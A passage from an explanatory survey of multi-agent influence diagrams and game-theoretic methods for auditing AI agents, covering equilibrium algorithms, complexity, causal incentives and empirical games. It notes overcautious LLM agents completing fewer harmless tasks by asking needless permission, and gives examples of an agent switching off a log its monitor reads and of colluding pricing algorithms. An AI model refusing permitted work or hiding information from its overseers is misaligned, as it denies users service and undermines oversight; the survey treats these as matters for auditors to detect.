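3. Find the payoffs of D's owner that lie downstream of D, since D cannot affect any others.
4. Look for an active path from the new node to anything that feeds into those payoffs.

If there is such a path, D′ is *s-reachable* from D.

To see whether Doctor relies on Poison, we attach the new node to Poison and treat Sick and Doctor as known. The route through Poison and Sick to Dead is a chain, and Bob's knowledge of Sick blocks it. The route through Patio is also blocked, because it contains a collider that Bob knows nothing about. No path is active, so Bob can ignore Alice's rule.

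When Alice decides about the poison, she knows only her own choice. A new node attached to Doctor would have an open route to Dead, so Poison relies on Doctor. Poison also relies on Patio, which feeds directly into Alice's payoff.

Patio also relies on Doctor, although Alice can see whether a doctor has come. The new node and Sick both have arrows into Doctor, so Doctor is a collider, and it is open because Alice observes it. Information can therefore pass from the new node through Doctor to Sick, and on to Dead. Alice treats the doctor's visit as evidence about the tree, but she cannot interpret it without knowing under what conditions Bob calls a doctor.

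The *relevance graph* collects these results, with a node for each decision and an arrow from D to D′ whenever D′ is s-reachable from D. For the Tree Killer, the arrows run from Poison to Doctor, from Poison to Patio and from Patio to Doctor. Finding everything that one decision relies on takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, so building the whole graph takes at most quadratic time. The test needs no probabilities or payoffs, so an auditor who knows what each agent sees and cares about can use it to work out whose strategies matter to whom.

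If the test finds no path, D does not rely on D′, whatever the numbers are. A path means that D would rely on D′ for some set of numbers, but it may not for the actual ones. In the two-price game, each price affects both sellers' payoffs, so the test gives arrows in both directions. But neither decision relies on the other, because pricing low is best whatever the other seller does.

Simultaneous decisions do not always create a loop in the relevance graph. If A's payoff does not depend on B's move, A can choose without considering B. Loops can also arise when one agent sees the other's move. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that uses an AI system to hire workers. The system can observe whether an applicant has a degree, but not whether the applicant is hard-working or lazy. What it can infer from the degree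 depends on which kind of worker goes to university. The worker's choice about university depends in turn on whether a degree leads to a job offer, so each decision relies on the other.

### Solving one component at a time

If the relevance graph has no loops, the analyst can start with a decision that relies on no others and work back. In the Tree Killer, the order is Doctor, Patio, Poison. Suppose a living tree is worth 10 to Bob and a doctor costs 3. A healthy tree survives, while a sick one dies with probability 0.9, or 0.3 if a doctor comes. Treating a sick tree is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to Bob, so he calls a doctor exactly when the tree is sick.

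Suppose the patio is worth 6 to Alice with a view and −2 without one. If the tree dies with probability p, building is worth 8p − 2. When a doctor has come, Alice can infer that the tree is sick, so p is 0.3 and building is worth 0.4. When no doctor has come, the tree must be healthy, so building is worth −2. She therefore builds only if she sees a doctor. If poison raises the chance of sickness from 0.1 to 0.8, it raises her expected payoff from 0.04 to 0.32, so she will use it if it costs less than 0.28.

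These results depend on Bob's rule. If Bob called a doctor every year regardless of the tree's health, Alice would learn nothing from the visit. A tree she had poisoned would die with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and building would be worth −0.08, so she would see the doctor and decide not to build.

When the relevance graph has loops, no single decision in a loop can come first. Koller and Milch therefore group the decisions into *strongly connected components*. Two decisions belong to the same component if each relies on the other, either directly or through a chain of other decisions. Arrows between components never form a loop, so the analyst can solve the components in order:

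1. Give every decision a temporary rule that uses each action with some probability.
2. Choose an unsolved component that relies on no other unsolved component.
3. Turn every decision outside it into a chance event that follows its current rule. This leaves a smaller game, which a standard program can solve as a game tree.
4. Replace the temporary rules in the component with the equilibrium found, and repeat until every component has been solved.

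When the analyst solves a component, every outside decision that the component relies on already has its final rule. The component does not rely on the outside decisions that still have temporary rules, so its solution still holds when those rules change later. Koller and Milch prove that the solution also holds when many of these rules change together. No agent can therefore gain by changing its rule at one decision.

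An equilibrium also requires that no agent can gain by changing several rules at once. This part of the proof uses *perfect recall*, the assumption that agents remember everything they have done and seen. An agent's later decision then never relies on its earlier ones, because the agent knows what it did and what it saw at the time. If an agent changes its rules at several decisions, it can restore the original rule at the last of them without loss, because that rule was optimal and stays optimal when earlier rules change. It can then do the same at the decision before that, and so on back to the first. This returns the agent to its original strategy without loss, so the changes cannot have been an improvement. The same argument works for whole components.

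The argument fails if agents forget. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) describes a game of matching pennies in which Bob submits heads or tails in advance and has to confirm it on the day, by which time he has forgotten what he submitted. If his two answers differ, he loses automatically. Suppose he plans to answer heads both times and Alice's move beats heads. He would still lose if he changed only one answer, so each answer is optimal given the other, but he would win if he changed both.

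### The Road experiment

Koller and Milch tested their algorithm on the road example. Each owner's decision relies on the decisions across the road and directly to the south, but not on those to the north, because the owner can see what has been built there. Each component therefore contains the decisions for two facing plots, and the algorithm solves the southernmost pair first.

Even four plots are too many for a payoff table. The game tree has only 3⁸ = 6,561 endings, but the table needs an entry for every combination of the owners' strategies. Each of the two southern owners can face 27 situations (three possible private facts times nine combinations of buildings to the north), and so has 3²⁷ strategies that do not involve randomising. Each of the two northern owners sees only a private fact and has 3³ such strategies. Multiplying these gives 3⁶⁰, or about 4.2 × 10²⁸ combinations. The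 paper gives 4.7 × 10²⁷, which is 3⁵⁸ and nine times smaller than the result of its own formula, but the error does not affect the conclusion.

With 34 plots, the full game tree would have 3⁶⁸ endings, about 2.8 × 10³². The algorithm solved this game in 1 hour and 21 minutes, and its running time grew polynomially with the number of plots. It was fast because the components were small, with only two plots in each of the 17. The tree for each pair has to branch on at most six things: the two plots to the north, the two private facts and the two decisions. It therefore has at most 729 endings, which Gambit, a standard game-solving program, can handle.

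This example suits the method unusually well because each component contains two decisions, however long the road is. A small change would remove this advantage. If every owner's payoff also depended on the total number of shops along the road, each owner would care about distant plots that they could not see. Northern and southern decisions would then rely on each other, so all 34 would form a single component. The same happens when sellers set prices at the same time in one online marketplace, where every price affects every seller's demand. Splitting the game is more likely to help an auditor when agents act in stages and later agents can see what they need to know about earlier ones, as in some supply chains.

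### When all decisions fall into one component

With only one component, the algorithm can't split the diagram, so it converts the whole thing into a game tree. The MAID still takes much less space than the tree, as Crowley (2004) points out in *Putting MAIDs in Context*, but it saves no time in finding an equilibrium. Koller and Milch thought their most pressing open problem was how to exploit the arrows inside a component.

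*A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (Blum, Shelton and Koller, 2006) does this by building on a method that Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson had developed for payoff tables and game trees. The method first adds bonuses to some actions, large enough to make the equilibrium obvious. It then gradually reduces the bonuses to zero, following the equilibrium as it moves, and ends at an equilibrium of the original game.

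At every step, the method must calculate how a small change in one agent's probabilities would affect the payoffs available to each other agent. With an ordinary payoff table, this takes time exponential in the number of agents. A MAID makes it a calculation on a Bayesian network, which standard methods can split into smaller calculations.

The usual technique groups the variables into overlapping clusters and arranges the clusters in a tree. Each variable must share a cluster with everything that has an arrow into it, and all the clusters containing a given variable must be connected in the tree. Each cluster needs a table with an entry for every combination of its variables' values, so a cluster of ten yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 entries and a cluster of forty needs about 10¹². The *treewidth* of a diagram is one less than the size of its largest cluster, when the clusters are chosen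 to make that size as small as possible. A chain has a treewidth of 1. Lengthening a road adds clusters without making them bigger, so its treewidth stays the same, but the treewidth of a square grid grows with the length of its sides.

Each step of Blum and colleagues' method takes time exponential in the treewidth, but if the largest cluster stays the same size, that time grows only with the cube of the number of agents. They tested the method on games whose decisions all fell into one component. In one of these, landowners along a road first plan a shop or a house and then build, after receiving an unreliable report of what a neighbour has planned. With nine landowners, the equivalent game tree has 2²⁶ endings, about 67 million. The method solved this game, while Gambit and the game-tree version of the method needed too much time and memory to attempt it. The method also solved chains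 of up to 21 agents with three actions each.

Blum and colleagues could not bound the number of steps, so the whole calculation may take very long even if each step is quick. Rounding errors can also push the calculation off its path and into a cycle, and it then has to restart with different bonuses. Only two of the chain games needed a restart, but landowner games of size eight needed 1.2 restarts on average.

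A bigger problem for an auditor is that these methods may find only one of many equilibria. Blum and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a MAID has more than one equilibrium, even if each payoff depends on just five decisions. When they ran their algorithm repeatedly on large games with agents arranged in a ring, nearly every run found new equilibria. Solving by components has the same weakness, because the analyst picks one equilibrium for each component, and a different choice could change the results for every component solved afterwards. An auditor who finds an equilibrium with competitive prices therefore has not ruled out another with collusive prices.

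### The cost of checking one agent

Finding an equilibrium of a MAID is PPAD-hard, because any payoff table can be redrawn as a MAID with one decision per agent. Checking whether a single agent could do better by changing its strategy is easy in a payoff table, or in a game tree whose players remember their own moves. It can be hard in a MAID, which may be exponentially smaller than the equivalent tree, so even a method that is fast relative to the size of the tree can be very slow relative to the diagram's.

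Fox and colleagues proved that deciding whether an agent could earn more than a stated amount, given everyone else's strategies, is NP^PP-complete. Solving an NP problem means deciding whether there is an answer that a computer could check quickly. Solving a PP problem means deciding whether a random process succeeds more than half the time, which can require adding up an exponential number of possibilities. The agent's problem combines the two difficulties, because the agent has to search for a good strategy, and working out what even one strategy earns is as hard as a PP problem.

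If the treewidth is bounded, the analyst can calculate payoffs quickly, but the search can still be long, and the problem is NP-complete. If the agent has only a few decisions and sees only a few things at each, the search is short, but calculating the payoffs is still hard, and the problem is PP-complete. In general, the analyst can expect a fast answer only when both restrictions apply.

Deciding whether a given profile is an equilibrium is coNP^PP-complete. The prefix "co" means that the short proof supports a "no" answer, and here that proof is a deviation that would benefit some agent. With bounded treewidth the problem is coNP-complete, and it remains coNP-hard even if the diagram contains no chance events.

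#### Remembering and forgetting

When treewidth is bounded, the hard cases come from agents that forget. Fox and colleagues say an agent has *sufficient recall* if the relevance graph contains no loop among that agent's own decisions. This is a weaker requirement than perfect recall. We can find such an agent's best strategy by improving one decision at a time, starting with a decision that relies on none of the agent's others. Each improvement is quick to compute when the treewidth is small.

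Without such a condition, choosing the best strategy is NP-hard for a single decision-maker even at a treewidth of two, with at most three values per variable. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon cite their own proof of this in *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (2012). In the hard cases, the decision-maker has to coordinate many decisions without seeing anything before each one, not even its own earlier choices.

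The difficulty remains even if agents have perfect memory, because each decision then needs an arrow from everything the agent making it has seen and done. In a ten-round version of the two-price game, a seller's last decision has 18 incoming arrows, so its rule must cover 2¹⁸ = 262,144 histories. The diagram has only 20 decisions, but its treewidth grows with every round. An analyst can keep the rules short by assuming that agents remember only the last few moves, but may then face the harder search.

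Mauá and colleagues also give an approximation algorithm. When both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are bounded, it finds a strategy within any chosen error of the best, in time polynomial in the size of the diagram and the inverse of the error. An auditor could use it to measure one system's deviation gain, because the problem has a single decision-maker when the other agents' strategies are fixed. The auditor would have to set the error well below the smallest gain that matters.

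#### Cases that are easier to solve

If the whole relevance graph has no loops, a MAID has what Fox and colleagues call *sufficient information*, and so has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. An analyst can find such an equilibrium in polynomial time if each decision has few arrows into it and the question about a better strategy is easy to answer.

A game can have sufficient information even if its agents do not see everything. In one example from the literature, a self-driving taxi decides whether to offer Alice a discount. It incurs a penalty if she refuses and it has not yet reached a quota of journeys. Alice cannot see how close it is to the quota, but her payoff depends only on the price and on whether she accepts. Her decision does not rely on the taxi's, so the analyst can solve it first. A game tree would show that Alice lacks information about the quota, but the relevance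 graph also shows that she does not need it.

Fox and colleagues can also find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time for MAIDs with sufficient recall and bounded treewidth, if a mediator gives its advice at each decision instead of all at the start. The timing of the advice also affects what the agents can earn. In another example, Alice is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and she sends Bob one of two costless signals before he decides whether to hire her. Bob gets 10 for hiring a hard worker, 0 for hiring a lazy one and 6 for hiring nobody.

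If the mediator gives all its advice at the start, Bob never hires Alice in any correlated equilibrium, so she gets 0 and he gets 6. If it waits until Alice knows her type, it can choose one of the signals at random, reveal it only to a hard-working Alice, and advise Bob to hire her if she sends it. A lazy Alice guesses the signal correctly half the time, so an Alice who sends it is hard-working with probability two thirds. Hiring her is then worth 20/3 to Bob, more than the 6 he gets by not hiring. On average, Alice gets 3.5 and Bob gets 6.5.

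### When no equilibrium exists

Fox and colleagues show that the matching-pennies game with the forgetful Bob has no equilibrium in *behavioural strategies*, in which agents randomise separately at each decision. If Bob always answers heads, or always tails, Alice can beat him every time. If he tosses a coin for each answer, his two answers differ half the time, and then he loses automatically. By Nash's theorem, the game still has an equilibrium in *mixed strategies*, in which agents randomise once at the start over complete plans. Bob could toss a single coin, write down "heads both times" or "tails both times", and follow the note.

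In games where agents may forget, deciding whether a behavioural equilibrium exists is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. Like EXPTIME-hardness, this rules out any polynomial-time algorithm, and it does so without relying on an unproved assumption. Sufficient recall guarantees that a behavioural equilibrium exists, and checking whether a game has sufficient recall takes only polynomial time.

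Some agents cannot remember whether they have already acted. Fox and colleagues call these *absent-minded* and use the example of a driver who approaches two identical exits. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. A driver who always does the same thing gets at most 1, and randomising once at the start does not help. Leaving with probability 1/3 at each exit gives an average of 4/3. Randomising separately at each exit therefore does better than any plan fixed in advance, which is the reverse of Bob's situation.

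These problems matter for AI agents because many have limited memory. An agent that loses its early messages when its context fills up is forgetful. One that applies the same rule in every round, with no record of earlier rounds, is absent-minded. Fox and colleagues add that a team with poor communication behaves like a single agent with poor memory. An auditor who assumes that such systems remember everything could compute an equilibrium that they cannot play.

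### Situations that are awkward to draw

A MAID contains the same decisions whatever happens, so it suits games in which everyone always gets a turn. Crowley gives the example of the centipede game, in which two players take turns and either can end the game at any move. With six moves, the game tree has seven endings. In a simple MAID, the last payoff depends on all six decisions and needs a table of 2⁶ = 64 rows, most of which describe moves after the game is over. Negotiations that either side can break off have the same structure. Hammond and colleagues (2021) show that a careful conversion never makes a MAID larger than the tree, but the analyst may still gain little from using a MAID for such games.

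Repeated pricing is also awkward to model because a MAID has a finite number of nodes, so a diagram of the two-price game must stop after a fixed number of rounds. Each round forms a component of two decisions, because both sellers know everything about the earlier rounds. The algorithm starts with the last round, where pricing low is best whatever has happened before. It then works backwards and finds that pricing high gains nothing in any earlier round, so the result is low prices throughout. Strategies that keep prices high by threatening retaliation need the sellers to expect another round, so an auditor who used this diagram would miss the collusion that patient sellers can sustain in an open-ended market.

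MAIDs also assume that the agents agree about which game they are playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, by Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, extends the diagrams to agents with different beliefs about the game or about one another's beliefs, which standard MAIDs cannot in general represent. Pricing agents from rival firms may well disagree about the game, since neither firm knows exactly what the other has told its agent to pursue.

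Even when a situation is easy to draw as a diagram, somebody has to supply the numbers. In *Multi Agent Influence Diagrams for DeFi Governance*, Nag, Gupta and colleagues (2024) modelled votes on the rules of a blockchain lending service. They assumed that all voters behave alike, to keep the model tractable, and chose the payoffs themselves, such as 100 for tightening the rules when collateral is risky and market sentiment is bad. In their basic model, each voter's payoff depends on its own vote and two chance events, but not on other voters' choices. The relevance graph therefore has no arrows, and the analyst can solve each voter's decision separately. The paper's introduction describes voters who follow the crowd or defer to influential token holders, and a model of that behaviour would need arrows between the votes.

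## Reading incentives from a causal model of the game

Invented payoffs, like those in the model of blockchain voting, weaken any conclusion that depends on them. But in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) argue that an analyst can answer some questions about incentives without payoffs, using only the arrows of a MAID, provided that the arrows show cause and effect. They call a MAID with this property a *causal game*.

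In a causal game, when someone outside the game forces a variable to take a certain value, the arrows into that variable stop mattering, and everything else responds to its own causes as before. An ordinary MAID may not have this property. For example, a model with an arrow from a symptom to a disease can give the right probabilities, but it would predict that suppressing the symptom cures the disease.

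Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved two tests of this kind for a single agent making one decision. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if the agent can benefit from influencing that variable. A graph allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to one of the agent's payoffs. An agent has a *response incentive* if its choice depends on the variable under every optimal decision rule. To test for this, the analyst deletes the arrows from any observations that cannot help the agent and checks whether a path still leads from the variable to the decision.

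Suppose a human reviewer reads a trading agent's reports. If the causal model has no path from the agent's decision through the reviewer's opinion to the agent's payoff, the agent has no incentive to sway the reviewer, whatever the probabilities and payoff values are. If there is such a path, some values would create the incentive, but the actual ones may not.

The tests also do not distinguish good influence from bad. Hammond and colleagues apply them to a robot that helps a person whose goals it cannot see. The robot has two incentives, both of which its designers want. It has a response incentive to act on the person's goals, which it infers from what the person does, and a control incentive over the state of the world that its actions produce.

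Extending these tests to several agents is harder. For example, extra information never hurts a lone decision-maker who can ignore it, but it can hurt an agent whose rivals know it has the information. An incentive may also be present in some equilibria of a game and absent in others.

### More subgames, fewer empty threats

A subgame of a game tree contains everything that can happen after some point, and it cannot split an information set. Hammond and colleagues (2021) define subgames for MAIDs differently. A part of the diagram qualifies if it meets two conditions:

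- It contains every variable whose rule, probabilities or payoffs could affect the best choice at a decision inside it.
- It contains everything that lies on a path of arrows between two of its members.

The analyst then fixes the variables outside the part at particular values and solves what remains.

Suppose the firm in the hiring example has a vacancy for which only the worker's degree matters. Its AI system no longer needs to guess whether the worker is hard-working or lazy, so an analyst can solve its decision separately. The tree still has no subgame smaller than the whole game, because hard-working and lazy graduates share an information set. But the diagram has three smaller parts that the analyst can solve separately.

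The extra subgames help rule out empty threats. Hammond and colleagues (2021) describe two taxis that choose in turn between an expensive hotel and a cheap one next door. Suppose the second taxi's rule is to park at the expensive hotel whatever the first does. The first taxi's best response is to take the cheap hotel, and this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. But if the first taxi took the expensive hotel anyway, the second would earn 3 at the cheap hotel and only 2 beside its rival, so it would not carry out its threat. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such threats by requiring an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. If neither taxi randomises, the game has three Nash equilibria, and only one is subgame-perfect.

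For the new vacancy, suppose the firm gains 3 by hiring a graduate, loses 2 by hiring anyone else, and gets 0 if it hires nobody. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and getting a degree reduces a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. In one equilibrium, the firm rejects everybody and nobody studies. Rejecting a graduate would be a mistake, but the firm never meets one. This equilibrium counts as subgame-perfect in the tree because no subgame there starts with the firm facing a graduate. The diagram does have such a subgame, and in it the firm prefers to hire, so the diagram's only subgame-perfect outcome is that every worker studies and gets a job.

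Subgame perfection cannot help when decisions rely on each other in a loop, because the whole loop belongs to one subgame. *Trembling-hand perfection* is stricter and requires each strategy to remain a best response when the other agents occasionally make mistakes. Hammond and colleagues (2021) apply it to two governments whose algorithms decide whether to launch cyberattacks on each other. The game has one equilibrium in which neither government attacks and another in which both do. If each side might attack by accident, however rarely, attacking becomes the better choice, so only the equilibrium with mutual attacks meets this requirement. A stricter definition of rational play can therefore lead an auditor to forecast a worse outcome.

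### What PyCID can solve

PyCID is a free Python library that draws MAIDs, works out which decisions rely on which, and computes equilibria. It finds every subgame-perfect equilibrium in which no agent randomises, whereas Koller and Milch's algorithm finds only one equilibrium. For games where agents must randomise, PyCID uses other game-solving programs.

Hammond and colleagues (2023) compared how long it takes to find an equilibrium from the causal diagram and from the game tree. They used games with up to nine agents, each of which places a coin heads or tails up. The first agent wins if every coin shows heads, and the others play matching pennies in pairs. All the agents move at once, so the tree has no smaller subgames, but each pair forms a subgame in the diagram. With nine agents, finding an equilibrium was about a thousand times faster from the diagram than from the tree.

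The researchers designed this game to split into pairs, and they expect no such time saving in games without smaller subgames. The game is also small, with nine agents who have two options each, whereas Koller and Milch's road example has 34 plots. The result shows that using subgames can save a lot of time, but it doesn't show that PyCID can handle a market.

### A node for every rule

A MAID shows what affects what during play, but not how agents came to choose their rules. A *mechanised graph* adds this information by giving every variable a second node for whatever governs it. This is the agent's rule for a decision, the probabilities for a chance event, and the formula for a payoff. Arrows among the new nodes show what an agent needs to know to choose its best rule. The relevance graph is the part of the mechanised graph that contains only the agents' rules.

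Fox and colleagues draw a mechanised graph for an example in which a taxi may offer Alice a discount. Two arrows point to the taxi's rule, one from Alice's acceptance rule and one from the taxi's own payoff formula. Only one arrow points to Alice's rule, from her payoff formula.

Suppose, for example, that the full price is 10, the discounted price is 8, and the journey costs the taxi 9 to provide. Alice values the journey at 9, so she refuses at 10 and accepts at 8, whatever the taxi's reasons for setting the price. If she refuses while the taxi is below its quota of journeys, the taxi pays a penalty of 3, so it prefers to offer the discount and lose 1. Above the quota there is no penalty for a refusal, so the taxi asks the full price.

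If Alice valued the journey at 11, she would accept the full price and the taxi would never offer a discount. A change in her payoffs can therefore change both her rule and the taxi's, while a change in the taxi's penalty can change only the taxi's rule. The probability of being below the quota has no arrow to the taxi's rule, because the taxi knows whether it has met the quota before it sets a price. A busier month changes how often the taxi offers discounts, but not the conditions under which it would offer one.

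A mechanised graph can also show dependencies that the plain diagram does not. *Discovering Agents* (2022) gives the example of a system that recommends content to a person whose opinions may shift as a result. The system's rule depends on how the person's opinions change after seeing the content, and only the mechanised graph shows this. This matters to an auditor because such a system may behave differently towards people who are easier to influence. The paper also provides algorithms to help analysts draw the right graph. The algorithms identify a variable as a decision if its rule changes in response to changes elsewhere in the system.

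### Who knows about a change

The effect of a new regulation depends on whether agents learn of it before they choose their rules. If they do, the analyst has to solve the changed game. If they do not, the analyst solves the original game, holds the agents' rules fixed, and then applies the change.

Suppose the taxi's penalty starts at 0.5. A refusal then costs less than a discounted journey, so the taxi always asks the full price and Alice always refuses. The city raises the penalty to 3 to get more people into taxis. A company that knows about the increase will offer discounts when it is below the quota, and Alice will accept them. If the taxi's software keeps its old rule, Alice still refuses, and the increase only makes the company pay larger penalties.

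Ignorance can also make the effect of a regulation harder to predict. In the original hiring game, the firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker. Half of workers are hard-working. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the firm hires people without degrees, so workers get 5. The firm could have any rule for graduates, since there are none.

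Suppose the government sends everyone to university. A firm that knows this will realise that it cannot infer temperament from a degree. Hiring gives it an average payoff of 0.5 and rejecting gives −0.5, so it hires everyone, and workers' average payoff is 3.5 after the cost of studying. A firm that does not know this applies its untested rule for graduates, so workers' average payoff is 3.5 if the rule is to hire them and −1.5 if it is to reject them.

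Hammond and colleagues (2023) also modelled a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers charging existing customers more than new ones. In the model, two insurers compete for a customer who already has a policy with one of them. A policy costs £206 to provide and is worth £296 to the customer. Switching insurers costs £38, and 28% of customers never switch. Insurers would know about the ban in advance, so the researchers solved the game again with the ban in place. Before the ban, insurers charged new customers £206 and existing ones £244. After it, one insurer charged everybody £288 and the other £250. The regulator had predicted that customers would benefit, but in the model they were about £29 worse off on average.

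However, the reported post-ban prices are not an equilibrium. Customers of the more expensive insurer who are willing to switch would pay £288 either way, including the cost of switching. If they leave, their insurer could keep them by charging £287. If they stay, the cheaper insurer is attracting nobody and could charge its existing customers £295. However these customers divide between leaving and staying, at least one insurer could gain by changing its price. The example illustrates the method, but its figures are not good evidence about the ban.

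Often only some agents know about a change to the game. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, mentions a disruption at one firm in a supply chain, whose overall effect depends on whether each of the other firms knows about it and how they adapt. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend causal games to cover such cases. They prove that four operations are enough to build any change to a game: fixing a variable's value, fixing the rule that determines a variable, adding a variable and removing one. Each agent then chooses its own rule knowing only the changes it can see. The extension suits AI agents from different developers, since one may have adapted to a new regulation while another still follows a rule from before it.

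### Four reasons to care about a decision

In 2007 Avi Pfeffer and Ya'akov Gal identified four *reasoning patterns* that can give an agent a reason to prefer one action to another. An analyst can look for each pattern in a MAID. If a decision fits none of them, the agent making it has no reason to prefer any action, provided that agents ignore information that makes no difference to them. An auditor can use the patterns as a checklist for each decision a system makes.

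| Pattern | What the graph must contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | A path from the decision to its owner's payoff that avoids other agents' decisions | A seller cuts its price and gains customers |
| Manipulation | The decision affects another agent's payoff, and that agent sees the effect before making a choice that matters to the owner | A seller cuts its price until a rival prefers to leave the market |
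| Signalling | The owner knows something that matters to another agent, which sees the owner's decision before making a choice that matters to the owner | A hard worker gets a degree to impress a firm |
| Revealing or denying information | The decision changes what another agent learns before making a choice that matters to the owner | An agent switches off a log that its monitor would have read |

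An agent can signal only what it knows, but it can reveal or hide information it has never seen. For example, it can switch off a log without knowing what the log would have contained.

The order of play can change which patterns are present. When two sellers, A and B, each set a price once without seeing the other's, each decision has only a direct effect. If B sees A's price before setting its own, A can also use its price to manipulate B. The threat of retaliation in a repeated pricing game works the same way. An auditor looking for collusion might therefore begin with the decisions that other sellers can observe and respond to.

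Dimitrios Antos and Pfeffer used the patterns in 2008 to simplify games. Their algorithm finds decisions that fit no pattern and treats each one as a random choice that ignores everything its owner sees. This can remove patterns elsewhere. For example, if an agent's only reason to send a message was to influence a decision that is now random, the algorithm can simplify the decision to send the message too. It repeats the process until nothing changes, and the analyst then solves the remaining game. In some games this makes finding an equilibrium exponentially faster. PyCID includes tests for all four patterns.

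### From a possible incentive to actual behaviour

A graph cannot show how strong an incentive is. The taxi's mechanised graph is the same whether the penalty is 0.5 or 3, but the taxi offers discounts only at the higher penalty. An auditor who finds a path therefore still has to estimate the payoffs. If there is no path, the auditor can rule out the incentive only if the analyst has included every arrow that belongs in the graph.

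A system with a strong incentive may still not act on it. The arrows between rules in a mechanised graph depend on an assumption about how agents choose, usually that each plays a best response. Hammond and colleagues (2023) allow other assumptions, such as that agents play an approximately best response, but the analyst has to pick one. A system may miss an opportunity that its training never led it to explore. It may also do harm without an incentive to do so. For example, some pricing algorithms may collude because they discard competitive strategies too early.

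A graph alone is also not enough to establish intentions. Hammond and colleagues (2023) describe two warehouse robots, one that fetches orders and one that patrols to repair breakages. Patrolling can block the first robot. When the first robot is moving quickly and might break something, the second robot earns 5 on average by patrolling and 4 by staying put. It would still prefer to patrol if the first robot were going to be blocked anyway, so under their definition it does not intend the obstruction. An auditor would need to know the payoffs and the first robot's behaviour to reach this conclusion.

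### Language-model agents

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), LLM agents draw their own diagrams. Before starting a task, the agent uses functions based on PyCID to set out its possible actions, its objectives and the outside factors that affect them. A program checks the diagram for loops and disconnected parts, then adds a written version to the agent's prompt. The agent can revise the diagram as it works.

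The researchers tested this on three safety benchmarks. One contains 4,050 cases in which a coding agent receives harmful code or a request to write some. An agent based on GPT-4o refused in 47% of these cases, compared with 31% under the benchmark's own safety prompt and 18% under a basic prompt. The harmful code still succeeded in 42% of cases. On a benchmark of phone tasks, some agents completed up to 14% fewer harmless tasks, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages.

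These diagrams contain only one decision-maker, so they cannot show how agents respond to one another. The higher refusal rates also don't show that the diagrams were accurate, since thinking through possible consequences could make an agent more careful even if some of the arrows were wrong. The models are several generations old, and neither these experiments nor the worked examples of causal games involve agents deployed at scale.

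## The case for simulating the system and solving an empirical game

A causal graph leaves out the payoffs, and usually nobody can write them down for a working market, but it may be possible to measure them. For example, the owner of an online marketplace could run a copy of it with different pricing agents and record what each one earns. Wellman and colleagues base *empirical game-theoretic analysis* on this approach. They argue that many systems are too complicated to specify as a game but can still be run, either for real or in a simulator.

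They also argue that simulation alone is too flexible, because an analyst can produce almost any result by choosing how the simulated agents behave. Game theory narrows the possibilities to behaviour that agents would stick to if they knew the payoffs of the alternatives. An *empirical game* combines the two methods. It is a payoff table for a chosen set of strategies, which the analyst estimates by running the simulator or the systems themselves.

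The method is about 25 years old. In 2001 William Walsh used simulations to estimate payoffs for bidding strategies in a supply-chain auction, then solved the game those payoffs defined. Researchers at IBM soon did the same for pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents, though with only three strategies. A later study used an empirical game to explain why a 2003 competition between trading programs had bouts of ruinous price cutting.

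### The loop

The analyst builds the table in stages:

1. Choose a few strategies for each agent.
2. Run the simulator many times for each strategy profile.
3. Average each agent's earnings to fill in the payoff table.
4. Solve the table for an equilibrium.
5. Search for a strategy outside the table that would earn some agent more against that equilibrium.
6. Add any such strategy to the table and go back to step 2. Stop when the search finds nothing or the computing budget runs out.

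One row of the table can represent a whole program, such as a language model with a particular prompt, so the table stays small even when each program can react to a huge number of situations.

Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with three bidders and three items sold one after another. The highest bidder wins each item and pays its own bid. Each bidder always bids a fixed fraction, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, of what the item would add to the value of its winnings so far. There are 27 strategy profiles, but the bidders are interchangeable, so only ten are distinct. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations of each distinct profile. When all three bid 0.3, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder that alone switched to 0.5 would earn 44.2, and one that switched to 0.7 would earn 28.9, so it is an equilibrium for all three to bid 0.3.

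An analyst can sometimes predict the payoffs in a new row without simulating them. Averaging the payoffs of the neighbouring strategies gives an estimate of 47.85 for a bidder who switches to 0.4. The simulated payoff was 50.48, which is higher than the estimate but still below 51.5, so the equilibrium holds.

### Ten rounds of the two-price game

The two-price game shows how much the result can depend on which strategies are in the table. Suppose A and B play it for ten rounds and the analyst starts with only one strategy in the table, "always low". Each seller earns 2 per round, or 20 in total.

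The analyst then adds the strategy "copy", which starts with a high price and afterwards repeats the rival's last price. Two copying sellers price high in every round and earn 30 each. Against a copying seller, "always low" earns 4 in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 22. A seller who switched from copying to "always low" would earn 8 less, so high prices are now an equilibrium. Low prices remain an equilibrium too, because copying a rival who always prices low earns 19, which is less than the 20 from "always low".

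Next, the analyst adds "copy, but go low in the last round". The table below gives the row seller's total first.

| | Always low | Copy | Copy, low at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always low** | 20, 20 | 22, 19 | 22, 19 |
| **Copy** | 19, 22 | 30, 30 | 28, 31 |
| **Copy, low at the end** | 19, 22 | 31, 28 | 29, 29 |

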